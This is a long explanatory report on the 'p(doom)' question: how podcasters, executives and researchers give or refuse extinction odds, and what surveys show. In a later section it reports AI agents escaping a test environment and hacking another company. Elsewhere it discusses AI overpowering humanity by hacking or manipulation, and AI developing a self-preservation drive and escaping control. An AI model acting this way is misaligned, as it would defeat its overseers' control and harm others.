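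Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer, the hosts of Hard Fork, appear in lists of p(doom)s at 5–15% and 5%, without dates or definitions. In December 2024 they made an episode called "What's Your P(Dyson Sphere)?", a play on the stock question, about a conference in Berkeley. The conference had a poster for attendees to predict when various milestones would arrive, including a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun. Roose asked Newton whether the conference had made him more optimistic or more pessimistic. Newton chose neither and said he was taking AI more seriously, because he hadn't been fully committed to the idea that superintelligence could arrive within about five years. Listeners could not have learned about this change in his thinking from a 5% estimate alone.

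### Doom Debates

Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur and investor, built a show, Doom Debates, around the question. It had reached 167 episodes by June 2026, including one that advertised "a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom)". In a typical debate, a chapter headed "What's Your P(Doom)?" comes within the first few minutes. Shapira then takes the guest through the "doom train", a series of arguments for expecting catastrophe, until the guest rejects one.

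Shapira is an advocate as well as an interviewer. His show's stated mission is to raise awareness of "imminent extinction from AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any job a person can) and to improve the quality of debate. His own p(doom) is 50%. In *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, he debates a political commentator, and the debate is described as a chance to see whether either man can change the other's p(doom). At a live conference edition, *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (2026), challengers queued to dispute his claims, and half the audience could bring on the next challenger by raising flags.

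Asking at the start and again at the end gives each debate a result, because the audience can see whether the guest's number changed. Few guests have moved. A chapter in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite*, Shapira's conversation with the hosts of another show, is billed as explaining why guests never change their minds "(and the one who did)". A change can also supply an episode's title, as in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, with Liam Robins. Robins had written a post called "My P(doom) is 3.38%. Here's Why", and doubling that figure gives less than 7%. A title can include a number even when the guest doesn't give one. Casey Muratori, a programmer, declined to state a p(doom), and his episode was called *Even 0.1% P(Doom) Is Unacceptable*.

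### How Destiny got to 5%

Steven Bonnell, a political streamer known as Destiny, came on the show in February 2026, in *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*. He chanted the question before Shapira could ask it, then asked whether doom meant the destruction of the whole planet, over what period, and by AI alone. Shapira replied that doom was "a variable definition", suggested the permanent end of humanity's future, and said Bonnell could define it however he wanted.

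So Destiny chose which outcomes to estimate. He put the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next hundred years at less than 1%. For a disaster that left less than a tenth of humanity alive, he said probably less than 5%.

He then accepted almost every argument on the doom train. He agreed that AI could far surpass the human brain, which evolved to survive and reproduce rather than to reason. He agreed that a sufficiently advanced AI could probably overpower humanity by hacking its systems or manipulating its people. He also agreed that great intelligence doesn't guarantee human morality, and pointed out that humans farm and kill less intelligent animals. Yet when Shapira asked whether there was at least a 1% chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years, Destiny said the chance was probably lower. He had never seen AI do anything that looked like a threat to humanity, and admitted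 that he was "vibing it".

Destiny's main objection was that people would notice the danger in time, as they did when they saw what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki and drew back from using them. He said data centres need so much power that governments could find them and shut them down, as they can look for the machines that enrich uranium. Shapira replied that people who like AI and make money from it may not want to switch it off. He also doubted that a superintelligence would need a data centre, because the human brain runs on about 20 watts, and he thought a 2026 laptop would be enough. Later he argued that the good character a company trains into one model may be lost when that model helps to write the next. Destiny mostly agreed, but when Shapira suggested "a few percent" over twenty years, Destiny said his own estimate was still low.

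Shapira got further by asking about an intermediate step: the chance of a "warning shot" within ten years, meaning an AI disaster serious enough to alarm everyone. Destiny started at less than 5%, wondered whether AI bots had already influenced American politics, and ended at 15–25%. He was 90% optimistic that people would get AI under control after such a warning, though he said he had to be optimistic because he was human. Ten minutes later Shapira asked one last time for the chance of AI doom in the next twenty years, and Destiny said he would "up it to five percent".

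The size of the increase is uncertain because the questions differed. The opening "less than 1%" covered extinction from every cause over a century, while the final 5% covered AI doom over twenty years. The closest match to the final question is the takeover question, which he had answered with less than 1% over ten years. At a steady rate, that would be less than 2% over twenty years, so his estimate at least doubled. He named no argument that had persuaded him, and said afterwards that "conceptually" he was pretty much where he had been. Shapira had kept pressing him to go higher, so some of the increase may have been politeness.

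Destiny's 5% can be roughly checked against his other answers. He gave a 15–25% chance of a warning shot and a 10% chance of failing to control AI after one, which multiply to only 1.5–2.5%. The rest would have to come from catastrophes without a warning or from the second decade. But he also said that a serious hacking attack or a physically destructive event would raise his p(doom) by 20 or 30 points almost at once, to 25–35%. His earlier answer implied 10% after roughly the same sort of event, and neither man mentioned the conflict.

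### From an answer to a clip

Most guests give a percentage without first agreeing on the event, period and condition it refers to, because that is quicker. One guest, Destiny, asked for a definition, and his host told him to pick one. The number suits editors because it seems to make sense on its own.

The teaser for Destiny's episode, for example, includes his "Ninety percent is my optimism" but omits the condition, spoken just before it, that a major warning shot had already happened. On its own, the line sounds like a p(doom) of 10%, which is twice his final answer. The teaser ends on Shapira's last question, so viewers have to watch the episode to hear the reply, though they already know from the title that the number goes up.

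Lists of p(doom) figures leave out more of the context. One now gives Destiny's as 5%, without the twenty-year limit, and Mann's as 0–10%, although nobody had asked him for a p(doom). The number can also be used to introduce the speaker. When Peter Clarke of the podcast Team Futurism interviewed Shapira, the episode appeared on Shapira's site as *Living With a 50% P(Doom)*. Later interviewers ask about the published figure, and guests who have answered often enough develop a stock reply, as Geoffrey Hinton seems to have done with 10–20%.

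### What to ask next

Still, the question was useful in Destiny's case. He had agreed with Shapira for so long that a listener could have thought Shapira had convinced him, and it was only when he gave his number that he showed he still thought catastrophe very unlikely. That gave them a disagreement to investigate, which led them to the warning shot. A guest who says only that AI is "powerful and needs care" is much harder to question.

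A rough figure may also be enough for some decisions. Shapira told Destiny that anything between 10% and 90% justifies similar policies, but that at 5% he had some sympathy for pressing ahead, because the benefits of AI could be so large. Destiny replied that the acceptable risk depends on the size of the benefits, and compared AI to cars, which people keep driving despite the deaths. Two people with the same p(doom) could therefore want opposite policies, and an interviewer who asked only for the number wouldn't find that out.

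Shapira defends the term but has considered changing the question. A live call-in episode in the *Doom Debates* feed has a segment called "Should I Reframe the P(Doom) Question?" The interviews suggest follow-up questions that would recover much of what a number alone leaves out.

| Follow-up question | An answer from these interviews |
|---|---|
| What counts as doom? | Destiny separated extinction (less than 1%) from mass death (less than 5%) |
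| By when? | Shapira's 50% covers roughly the next 25 years |
| What has to happen first? | Destiny's 90% optimism assumed a warning shot |
| How likely is doom without AI? | Fridman thinks AI may save civilization from other threats |
| What would change your mind? | A serious attack would add 20 or 30 points to Destiny's figure |
| Do you act on it? | Shapira still saves for retirement |

Fridman's comparison can reverse what a p(doom) seems to imply about whether AI makes humanity less safe. In an invented example, AI brings a 10% risk of catastrophe but cuts the risk from everything else from 15% to 3%. The total risk falls from 15% to about 13%, so someone with a p(doom) of 10% could consistently believe that humanity is safer with AI.

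Bets are the usual test of whether people mean their probabilities, and Destiny asked whether anyone had bet against Shapira. Shapira can't collect if he is right, so somebody would have to pay him now and get the money back, with a large bonus, if the world survives. Shapira said that with a p(doom) of 99% he would take $1 million now and owe $10 million later, since he would repay only $100,000 on average. At 50% he wouldn't, because the average repayment would be $5 million.

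Looking at how people live is easier, but the evidence is ambiguous. Shapira's retirement savings make sense if he sees an even chance of needing them. At the Berkeley conference, Roose met someone who had stopped saving because they expected advanced AI to make money meaningless.

None of the hosts asked whether a guest's number came from their own reasoning or from other people's opinions, although Hinton's answer had changed a lot depending on which he used. Mann would have been a good person to ask, since he had just said he mostly deferred to expert forecasters on when superintelligence would arrive.

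## Who refuses to give a number, and why?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, won't state a p(doom), though both think the risk is above zero. Altman says he doesn't know how anyone could estimate it, and Hassabis says a number would imply precision that nobody has. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, also gave no figure when Lex Fridman asked for one. When Senator Chuck Schumer asked participants at an AI forum for theirs, some declined.

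### Sam Altman

On 30 July 2026, a reporter from a celebrity news site asked Altman on Capitol Hill for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), Altman called the odds "very low" but wouldn't give a number or even a range. He said that anyone willing to give an exact figure must be better than him at statistics or predicting the future.

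By September Altman sounded more worried. He predicted in an interview for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Scribner quotes him telling Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

A few days after that interview, an Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and Altman sat down for an hour with the editor-in-chief of *Fortune*. He told her that no gamble with humanity was acceptable, as Shontell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. When she asked about a 10% chance of extinction, he said he didn't know how anybody could make such an estimate, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). But he did call a 10% risk by the end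 of the decade unacceptable. He also insisted that OpenAI had never taken a risk like that and never would, Shontell (2026) added in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*

These statements are hard to reconcile. To know that OpenAI has never taken a 10% risk, Altman needs some idea of how large its risks have been. His "very low" in July was also an estimate, though not a numerical one. He probably has a rough upper limit in mind but no method he would want to defend in public. Geoffrey Hinton is in much the same position, but he gives a figure of 10–20%.

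Altman did mention numbers to *Fortune*, but he seems to have meant that the exact figure didn't matter. "Whether it's 10 or eight or six", he said, everyone involved has a tremendous responsibility and can't let egos or profit get in the way. The News International's *OpenAI's Sam Altman rules out IPO this year* (2026) quotes the remark but also reports, in its own words, that Altman considers even single-digit percentage risks completely intolerable. That may well be his opinion, but the lowest figure he mentioned was six, so the quote doesn't show whether he would accept a 3% or 0.1% risk.

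### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis gave a fuller explanation on the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025. Fridman asked him what he called a "ridiculous question", the probability that human civilization "destroys itself". Taken literally, that would include a nuclear war unrelated to AI, but Hassabis took the question to be about AI. In the podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he says he has no number because "it would imply a level of precision that is not there", and that he doesn't know how other people get theirs. He would say only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he found sobering enough.

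He then said he was unsure what the technology would be able to do, how fast it would take off, and how controllable it would be. He thought some of the problems might be easier than people expect, and others harder. He wanted about ten times as much research into the risks, and called for "cautious optimism", partly because he would be very worried about humanity's other problems if nothing like AI were on the way. A listener learns more from this than from "15%", but people who agreed with all of it could still disagree about whether "non-negligible" means 1% or 30%.

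Hassabis had refused before, on the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork in February 2024. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Demis Hassabis*, a LessWrong post that also covers the Hard Fork episode, paraphrases him as arguing that the disagreement between Hinton and Yann LeCun indicates that nobody knows, so putting a probability on the risk is nonsense.

### A colleague, a critic and a safety researcher

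Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. When *Fortune* asked her in August 2026 how likely that outcome was, she replied, "It's not zero," and said that anything beyond that was "just me guessing". Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out…*, also reports that she rejected Elon Musk's optimistic forecast that money won't matter by 2036, because she doesn't think anyone can predict what the future will look like.

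Sam Altman doesn't give a number. He told Shontell that AI will transform materials science, biotechnology and energy, and he believes it will eventually lead to cures for all diseases. If he can predict that much, he could presumably also say whether the chance of a disaster is closer to 1% or 20%.

LeCun thinks fears of extinction are badly overblown and dismisses any p(doom) estimate as a wild guess. But he also compares the risk of extinction from AI with the risk of a nuclear holocaust, which requires some idea of how likely each is. The comparison lets him reject the numbers and still tell people not to worry.

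Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist among safety researchers, also dislikes the question, but for reasons other than uncertainty. In the thread where he complained about people trading p(doom)s, he argued that a useful probability has to depend on what people do about the danger, and that two people with the same number can have very different ideas of what will happen. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

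### How good are the reasons?

Altman and Hassabis are right that there is no established method for calculating p(doom). But people can say how likely they think catastrophe is without one, and how useful their number is is a separate question.

Hassabis's argument from disagreement is weaker. When experts disagree, most people become less certain and settle somewhere in the middle. Averaging LeCun's figure of below 0.01% with Hinton's own view of just over 50% gives about 25%. Using the 10–20% that Hinton gives after allowing for other people's views gives 5–10%. These averages are crude, as the gap between them shows, but they aren't nonsense. Anyone who rejects them should be able to explain which man they trust more.

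False precision is a better objection, because people do hear "10%" as a finding. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, writes that the Anthropic researcher's figure "sounds scientific" and lends authority to what she considers a wild claim. The usual remedy is to give a range, but Altman wouldn't do that either. Hassabis does give rough numbers on other subjects. About twelve minutes before declining to give a p(doom), he told Fridman that AI would probably have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. Nobody has data on that, and listeners could easily take it too literally.

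Yudkowsky's objection is that the outcome depends on choices that people haven't made yet. Ibrahim gave *Fortune* a milder version when she said that doing nothing about the risks would lead "exactly where we don't want to go". Altman hasn't offered this as a reason for refusing, but he seems to share the premise. He told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in…* (2026)

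For most people, this is a reason to give two numbers. Someone might put the risk at 15% if the companies carry on as they are and 5% if they slow down (both figures are invented), and the ten-point difference would be more useful to a government than any average of the two. An executive has a harder problem, because predicting what AI companies will do partly means predicting the executive's own behaviour. If Altman announced a 10% chance of catastrophe, people could reasonably ask why he didn't do something to lower it. He could still give the two conditional figures without predicting his own decisions.

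The vagueness of the term, which other people rightly complain about, doesn't explain these refusals. TMZ asked Altman about AI wiping out humanity, and *Fortune* asked him about extinction by the end of the decade. Both questions were clearer than those most guests get, but he gave a figure for neither. Destiny dealt with the vagueness by asking what "doom" meant and then answering.

The last possible reason is the worry that any number will become a headline. None of these people gave that reason, though it would be understandable. Refusing doesn't keep anyone out of the headlines, as TMZ's title shows, or even keep a number out of them, as Casey Muratori found on *Doom Debates*. But people soon forget a refusal, while journalists were still repeating Dario Amodei's 10–25% three years after he said it.

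### Money and liability

Executives may stay quiet for commercial reasons. Shontell puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, and the company expects to sell shares to the public. A chief executive who named a 5% chance of human extinction might frighten off investors and customers. If something went badly wrong, lawyers could also quote the figure as evidence that the company knew about the danger.

The commercial explanation for refusing to give a number is still only a suspicion. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes the conflict of interest, in which executives warn of catastrophe while competing to build more powerful models, but gives no evidence that it explains anyone's silence about p(doom). Some evidence points against it. Amodei has the same commercial interests as Altman and gave a figure of 25% on stage. Altman himself told *Fortune* that, with so much happening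 in safety, this would be an "ill-advised" moment to go public, and put the share sale off until 2027. He probably would not have said that if his main concern were the share price. The legal motive is more plausible, since a lawyer would object less to "real risk" than to a percentage, but no public evidence supports that either.

### How "not zero" becomes ">0%"

Lists of p(doom) values also include people who refused to give one. One widely used list has Altman at ">0%", with a note that he called the risk "big enough to take seriously" in an October 2025 interview. It also has Hassabis at ">0%", citing the Hard Fork interview in which he called it nonsense to put a probability on the risk.

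The ">0%" entry is accurate, since both men think the risk is above zero. But it puts them on a scale they had declined to use, with almost no indication of where on it they belong. The same entry could cover LeCun's estimate and Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999999%. Of the people whose figures this report has discussed, it would exclude only Marc Andreessen, at 0%. Readers will probably take ">0%" to mean a very small number, because it looks like one. That may be about right for Altman, who says "very low". But Hassabis said in 2025 that the risk was probably non-negligible, and his entry is still based on the 2024 interview.

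Strictly, "not zero" means only that something is possible, as it is possible that an asteroid will destroy civilization next year. In conversation, people usually mean that a risk is big enough to worry about. Journalists also use the phrase for much larger risks. Scribner wrote that Anthropic researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, although one of them had said more than 10%.

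### The case for answering

People who want numbers object that verbal estimates make it hard to tell whether someone has changed their mind. Altman's "very low" in July and his "real risk" in September are compatible, because both could describe a 2% chance of extinction. But he may also have changed his mind. If he had said 2% in July and 6% in September, readers would know that he had.

*Will AI end everything?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, encourages people to make their own guess. The speaker takes one scenario, in which bad AI agents control the future, breaks the main argument for it into steps, and looks for the ones that fail. People who do this may not trust their final number, but they will know which step they doubt and can tell others.

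A refusal can also shield a company from scrutiny. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Altman told Shontell that the attack led to the "biggest single redirection" in OpenAI's safeguards and policy. Months earlier, Destiny had said that a serious hacking attack would add 20 or 30 points to his p(doom). Because Altman had given no number, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether his estimate had moved by 20 points or not at all, or ask whether the new safeguards were enough to bring it back down.

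Refusing to give a number doesn't fully shield Altman from scrutiny, because he did say that nobody should take a 10% risk with everyone's lives. Journalists and regulators can hold him to that and ask how OpenAI would know if it were about to take such a risk.

### Is 10–90% an answer?

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, appears in lists of p(doom) estimates at 10–90%, a figure from July 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. The range is so wide that it sounds like a joke or a polite way of declining to give a number. The odds at 90% are 81 times the odds at 10%.

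One way to see how much Leike's range of 10% to 90% commits him to is to ask how he would trade a ticket that pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe, ignoring the difficulty of collecting. Someone with a p(doom) of exactly 50% would buy the ticket for anything under 50 cents and sell it for anything over. If Leike meant that he couldn't narrow his credence any further, he would buy below 10 cents, sell above 90, and refuse to trade in between. A person who says only "not zero" would pay something for the ticket, perhaps a thousandth of a cent, but hasn't named a price at which they would sell.

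Leike's range is therefore an answer, though a very cautious one. It puts him at odds with LeCun and Andreessen at one end and Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy at the other, and above the median AI researcher's 5% in the survey by Grace and colleagues. But he may have meant the range of views he considers reasonable, as Holden Karnofsky did with the same numbers, in which case he did not give his own estimate.

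A range as wide as Leike's is enough for some purposes. He answered the practical question in 2023 by Liron Shapira's standard, under which anything from 10% to 90% justifies similar policies. Altman's "very low" probably means less than 10%, but "10 or eight or six" straddles that threshold.

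## Does a p(doom) show which group someone belongs to?

In the San Francisco Bay Area, people who work on AI use p(doom) to judge which group someone belongs to, and a very high or very low figure often goes with one side of the argument over how fast to build AI. The number is therefore some evidence of a person's friends and politics. It is much harder to tell whether anyone picks a number to fit in, because people also choose friends who share their beliefs, and friends persuade each other.

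### The number at parties

Andrew Marantz wrote about this social world in *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, published in the *New Yorker* in March 2024. In *The doom scale*, Nicole Levin, an executive at an AI startup, describes going to a house party in a San Francisco mansion whose ten residents all worked in tech. Soon after she joined a conversation, somebody asked for her p(doom) as casually as if they were commenting on the weather.

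Diana, a product manager, gave her p(doom) as 35%. She said that Kevin, a researcher at a big AI company, was at around 60%, but that he had just bought a Tesla, so perhaps he didn't really believe it. She also recited famous people's numbers from memory. She put Dario Amodei at 10–50%, and the top of that range is twice the 25% he has given in public.

Levin wondered whether "the end" meant extinction, mass unemployment or an economic crisis, but she saw no way to avoid answering and said maybe twenty percent. She considered this relatively low and attributed it to her optimism. It is four times the median answer in the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, so a number that seems relaxed at a party could alarm people at a machine-learning conference.

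Levin describes people with a high p(doom) as spending their money quickly and telling relatives not to save, and people with a low p(doom) as looking forward to endless abundance. This is one guest's impression, and the people she met sound less extreme than the types she describes. She also writes that p(doom) estimates guide billions of dollars of investment, but she doesn't report any investor's estimate.

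People also commonly ask about p(doom) at conferences. *Notes from LessOnline 2025*, an attendee's account of a gathering popular with LessWrong readers, lists the question among the usual conversation topics. The writer guessed that 80% of the people there worked in software and that 80% of those worked on AI. If so, 64% of attendees worked on AI, and for most people there the question was also about their job.

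*Information Dense Conference Badges* complains that it can take ten minutes to learn the basics about a stranger, and proposes badges that display more about the wearer. A commenter had liked the pins at that year's event, some of which were for "pDoom". In another comment, someone asked for a way to distinguish people who have an opinion on a subject from experts on it, which a p(doom) can't do.

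People also joke about the number. Isaac King, a LessWrong writer, remembered seeing a tweet about people being unwelcome in the effective altruists' "cuddle pile" because their p(doom) was too low, but couldn't find it again. In December 2023, the software engineer Grady Booch compared his p(doom) to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move to one corner and suffocate him. No evidence about AI could justify a probability that low, so he was mocking the question rather than giving an estimate.

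The phrase has also spread to people with no stake in the argument. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard started a label called p(doom) Records and released the album *Flight b741* on it that August. By September 2026, according to Axios, lawmakers and investors were also asking about the odds. As more people learn the term, knowing it becomes a weaker sign of which group someone belongs to, although the answer they give may still be a sign.

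### Doomers and accelerationists

Someone who gives a high number may be called a "doomer". Opponents of doomers often call themselves accelerationists, or e/acc (short for "effective accelerationism"), and want AI to advance as fast as possible. Marc Andreessen's p(doom) of 0% is consistent with that view.

People can't be grouped as neatly by their p(doom) as by the labels. Amodei and Elon Musk have both given figures of 20% or more, and both run companies that are racing to build more powerful AI. Kevin, whose figure is around 60%, also works for an AI company. A high p(doom) is a poor guide to whether someone wants AI development to stop, or even whether they are helping to speed it up.

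People who use "doomer" as an insult seldom mention a p(doom). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' low opinion of AI. After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, industry insiders, including OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed "doomers" and their rhetoric.

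The two sides can be friendlier in person. *Bending the Curve*, an attendee's account of a conference in Berkeley, says that accelerationists and people worried about AI mostly got along there and worked towards the same things.

Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* looks more closely at how a group might put pressure on newcomers. In July 2026, nearly 60 online content creators moved into a Berkeley conference centre for a month-long bootcamp partly funded by Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. When applications opened, Andreessen called the inner circle of AI doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift". Ronny Fernandez, one of the organisers, worried that the creators might agree with the organisers because they thought the organisers were cool. He didn't want anyone posturing as a doomer to impress the mentors.

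The organisers told the creators that they didn't have to post about AI at all, and Fernandez said he would encourage videos arguing against taking extinction seriously. The reporter watched hundreds of the creators' videos and saw none that argued this. The videos alone don't show whether pressure was the reason, because the organisers had also chosen the participants, sceptics were probably less likely to apply, and some creators may have found the arguments convincing.

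### The argument over the term

In January 2024, King urged people worried about AI to stop saying "p(doom)", partly because it is ambiguous. He called it a "shibboleth", a word that shows which group the speaker belongs to. He wrote that people inside the group celebrate when somebody powerful uses it, and that people outside reply with "doomer", which is catchier than any philosophical argument. He feared that outsiders would see doomers as a single group and dismiss them all as soon as one of them argued badly.

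King also thought that quoting a number was a bad way to persuade people. Most people, he argued, find it odd to put explicit probabilities on things and odd to think that AI might kill everyone, so hearing the two together makes it easy to reject both. Campaigners had convinced the world about climate change and nuclear war while mostly leaving the probabilities to academics, so he suggested plain sentences such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." He described the post as speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter.

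One commenter pointed out that people could reply to this sentence that every technology is risky and we are still alive, and saw no way to answer that without probabilities. The same commenter thought believing that AI might kill everyone was a far stronger sign of group membership than the term was. King replied that people react to familiar phrases more than to ideas, and that they are more receptive to talk of embryo selection than to talk of eugenics. He got some support from another commenter, who wanted to slow AI down but wouldn't identify as an effective altruist because of the movement's association with atheism.

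King may be right that the term "p(doom)" puts some listeners off. But dropping it probably wouldn't get rid of the "doomer" label, since Sacks and Lehane could attack doomers without mentioning anyone's odds.

Yudkowsky, whom many would call the leading doomer, has a similar complaint. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he says the number's actual social role is that of a "weird astrological sign". The post also quotes Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who declined to give an interviewer his p(doom). Nanda wasn't confident in his answer, and thought the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers made them seem more important than they are.

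A commenter there noticed that people with high numbers often recommend ignoring people with low ones, and vice versa. If that is common, the two groups' estimates could move further apart even if everyone answered honestly, because each group would hear fewer objections. Other commenters doubted that tribalism explained the term's popularity. One thought the main cause was anxiety, which can turn into tribalism but doesn't have to. Another thought the term spread because it is short enough to tweet or to shout across a house party.

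A later LessWrong post called p(doom) a dumb meme and argued that a forecast can hide the forecaster's power to choose. The writer imagines telling a spouse that there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years. The spouse might hear a lack of commitment and answer with 14%, and the exchange would make a divorce more likely. Similarly, a company head who predicts that rivals won't slow down is telling them not to expect restraint from that company either. The writer had also met people whose p(doom) was low because they assumed humanity would see the danger and slow down, but listeners could easily take the low number as a reason not to slow down.

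A commenter objected that even their best and worst choices would change the odds by less than 0.01 percentage points, so they could forecast AI catastrophe much as they would anything else. That seems right for most individuals, but not for a president or the head of a frontier lab. The writer replied that people also act as members of a culture and a country, and together have a great deal of control.

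One example in the post bears on whether a p(doom) shows group membership, although the writer used it for another purpose. People are guessing the number of beans in a jar. Someone guesses 1,000, and an expert who was about to write 5,000 sees that guess and writes 3,000 instead. The average of the two guesses falls from 3,000 to 2,000 because the first guess now counts twice, once on its own and once through its influence on the expert. Members of a social circle could converge on similar p(doom)s in the same way, by treating each other's numbers as evidence, without anyone trying to fit in.

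The other example is Gloomer, a natural pessimist who starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of extinction, learns of a promising safety technique, and ends at 9 to 1. Anyone who asks for his p(doom) will hear 90% and take him for a doomer, even though his odds have improved by a factor of 11. Levin is the opposite case, since she attributed her 20% to an optimistic nature. A p(doom) that seems to show someone's group may partly reflect their temperament.

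Liron Shapira of *Doom Debates* replied to the post, agreeing that arguing over 30% and 70% would waste a debate if nearly everyone were between 10% and 90%. But he said more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. They either dispute whether such a probability makes sense or give a figure like 0.1%, and their opinions on policy often follow from this. He cited a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who put p(doom) above 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who put it below 0.1%. He thought the debate became much clearer once both had given their figures.

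Shapira estimated that a guest's answer gives about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside his range, learning whether a guest is inside it gives 0.92 bits, so his estimate is about right. But he also called the range the "galaxy of saneness", which makes it a test that guests can fail. One reader replied that sanity depends on how people form their beliefs, not on what they believe.

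Another commenter defended asking people for their p(doom). The commenter said that many safety researchers are cheerful in person and will say only that the risk is "high" while privately expecting a catastrophe, but that they usually admit this when asked for a number.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking for p(doom) as a quick way to decide how to talk to someone who works at a frontier lab. If the answer is 80%, which is about the writer's own figure, the writer discusses what a person in that job should do. If it is below 1%, the writer assumes the person doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways". The writer concedes that people may be reluctant to hold or share unusual beliefs when they can see which beliefs are accepted. Anyone who expects to be thought ignorant for giving a low number has a reason to give a higher one.

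### Are people with low estimates less informed?

Field's 2025 survey tested whether experts who dismiss the risk know less about AI safety. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight concepts, four of them from AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements. Although the survey's title includes "P(doom)", Field didn't ask respondents for theirs, so the results can't show directly who gives high or low numbers.

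Field found two sets of opinions that tended to go together. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. Future AIs won't have goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, AI is an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself and escape control. People with the "tool" opinions tended to know less about AI safety. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

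Other links were weaker. One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different aims will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The correlation between knowing it and calling catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity with it accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion. People who assume that someone with a low p(doom) doesn't know the arguments will often be wrong.

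The abstract also makes the experts sound less informed than they were. It says only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it.

Safety researchers' answers differed most from those of the other groups. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average for "We can always just turn off our AIs" was 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. All nine of the safety researchers' published averages are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most came from a single fellowship, which also supported Field's research. They may agree with one another because the fellowship selected people who already held those opinions, because it taught them those opinions, or because they wanted to fit in.

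The opinions in each set also support one another. Anyone who thinks people can always turn AI off has good reason to think the danger is overstated, whatever their friends believe. Group loyalty would be a better explanation if unrelated opinions also went together. Field included one such opinion, that some AIs may deserve moral concern, and found that it barely correlated with the others.

Field also had participants read a short passage, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI misuse, and found no significant change in their opinions. He suggests that people may be defensive about their worldviews. But experts may also have seen the arguments before, or need more than a few minutes' reading to change their minds.

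### The Harvard audience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports polls that asked for probabilities. About 180 people came to Harvard on 11 March 2026 to hear Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give a short talk and then answer questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Soares and Kestin polled the audience anonymously before and after the event, and 89 people completed both polls.

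Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. The median for AI researchers in 2023 was 5%, though they had answered a slightly different question. After the talk, the median answer was in the 60–80% band, but the mean had risen only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people hadn't changed their answer.

This self-selected audience was unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who saw the same statement in a 2024 survey.

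| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, people's familiarity with the arguments had no significant correlation with their p(doom) estimates. If people picked up a high p(doom) by joining a community, those who knew the arguments best might have given the highest estimates. But this result is only weak evidence against the theory that p(doom) shows group membership, because people can learn the arguments from a book without joining a community, and some of the self-described experts may have been sceptics.

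The newcomers' larger increases are also hard to interpret. Newcomers had the most to learn from the talk, but they may also have been the most inclined to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares mention social pressure as a possible cause, and the anonymous poll would have reduced that pressure but not removed it. No comparison group heard a sceptic instead.

A test of the badge theory needs to vary who hears the answers, and neither study did. Researchers could randomly assign people to give their p(doom) anonymously, in front of doomers, or in front of accelerationists. If the answers given in front of an audience were closer to that audience's opinion than the anonymous answers were, people would be adjusting their numbers at least partly to fit in.

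## How do headlines change the stated odds?

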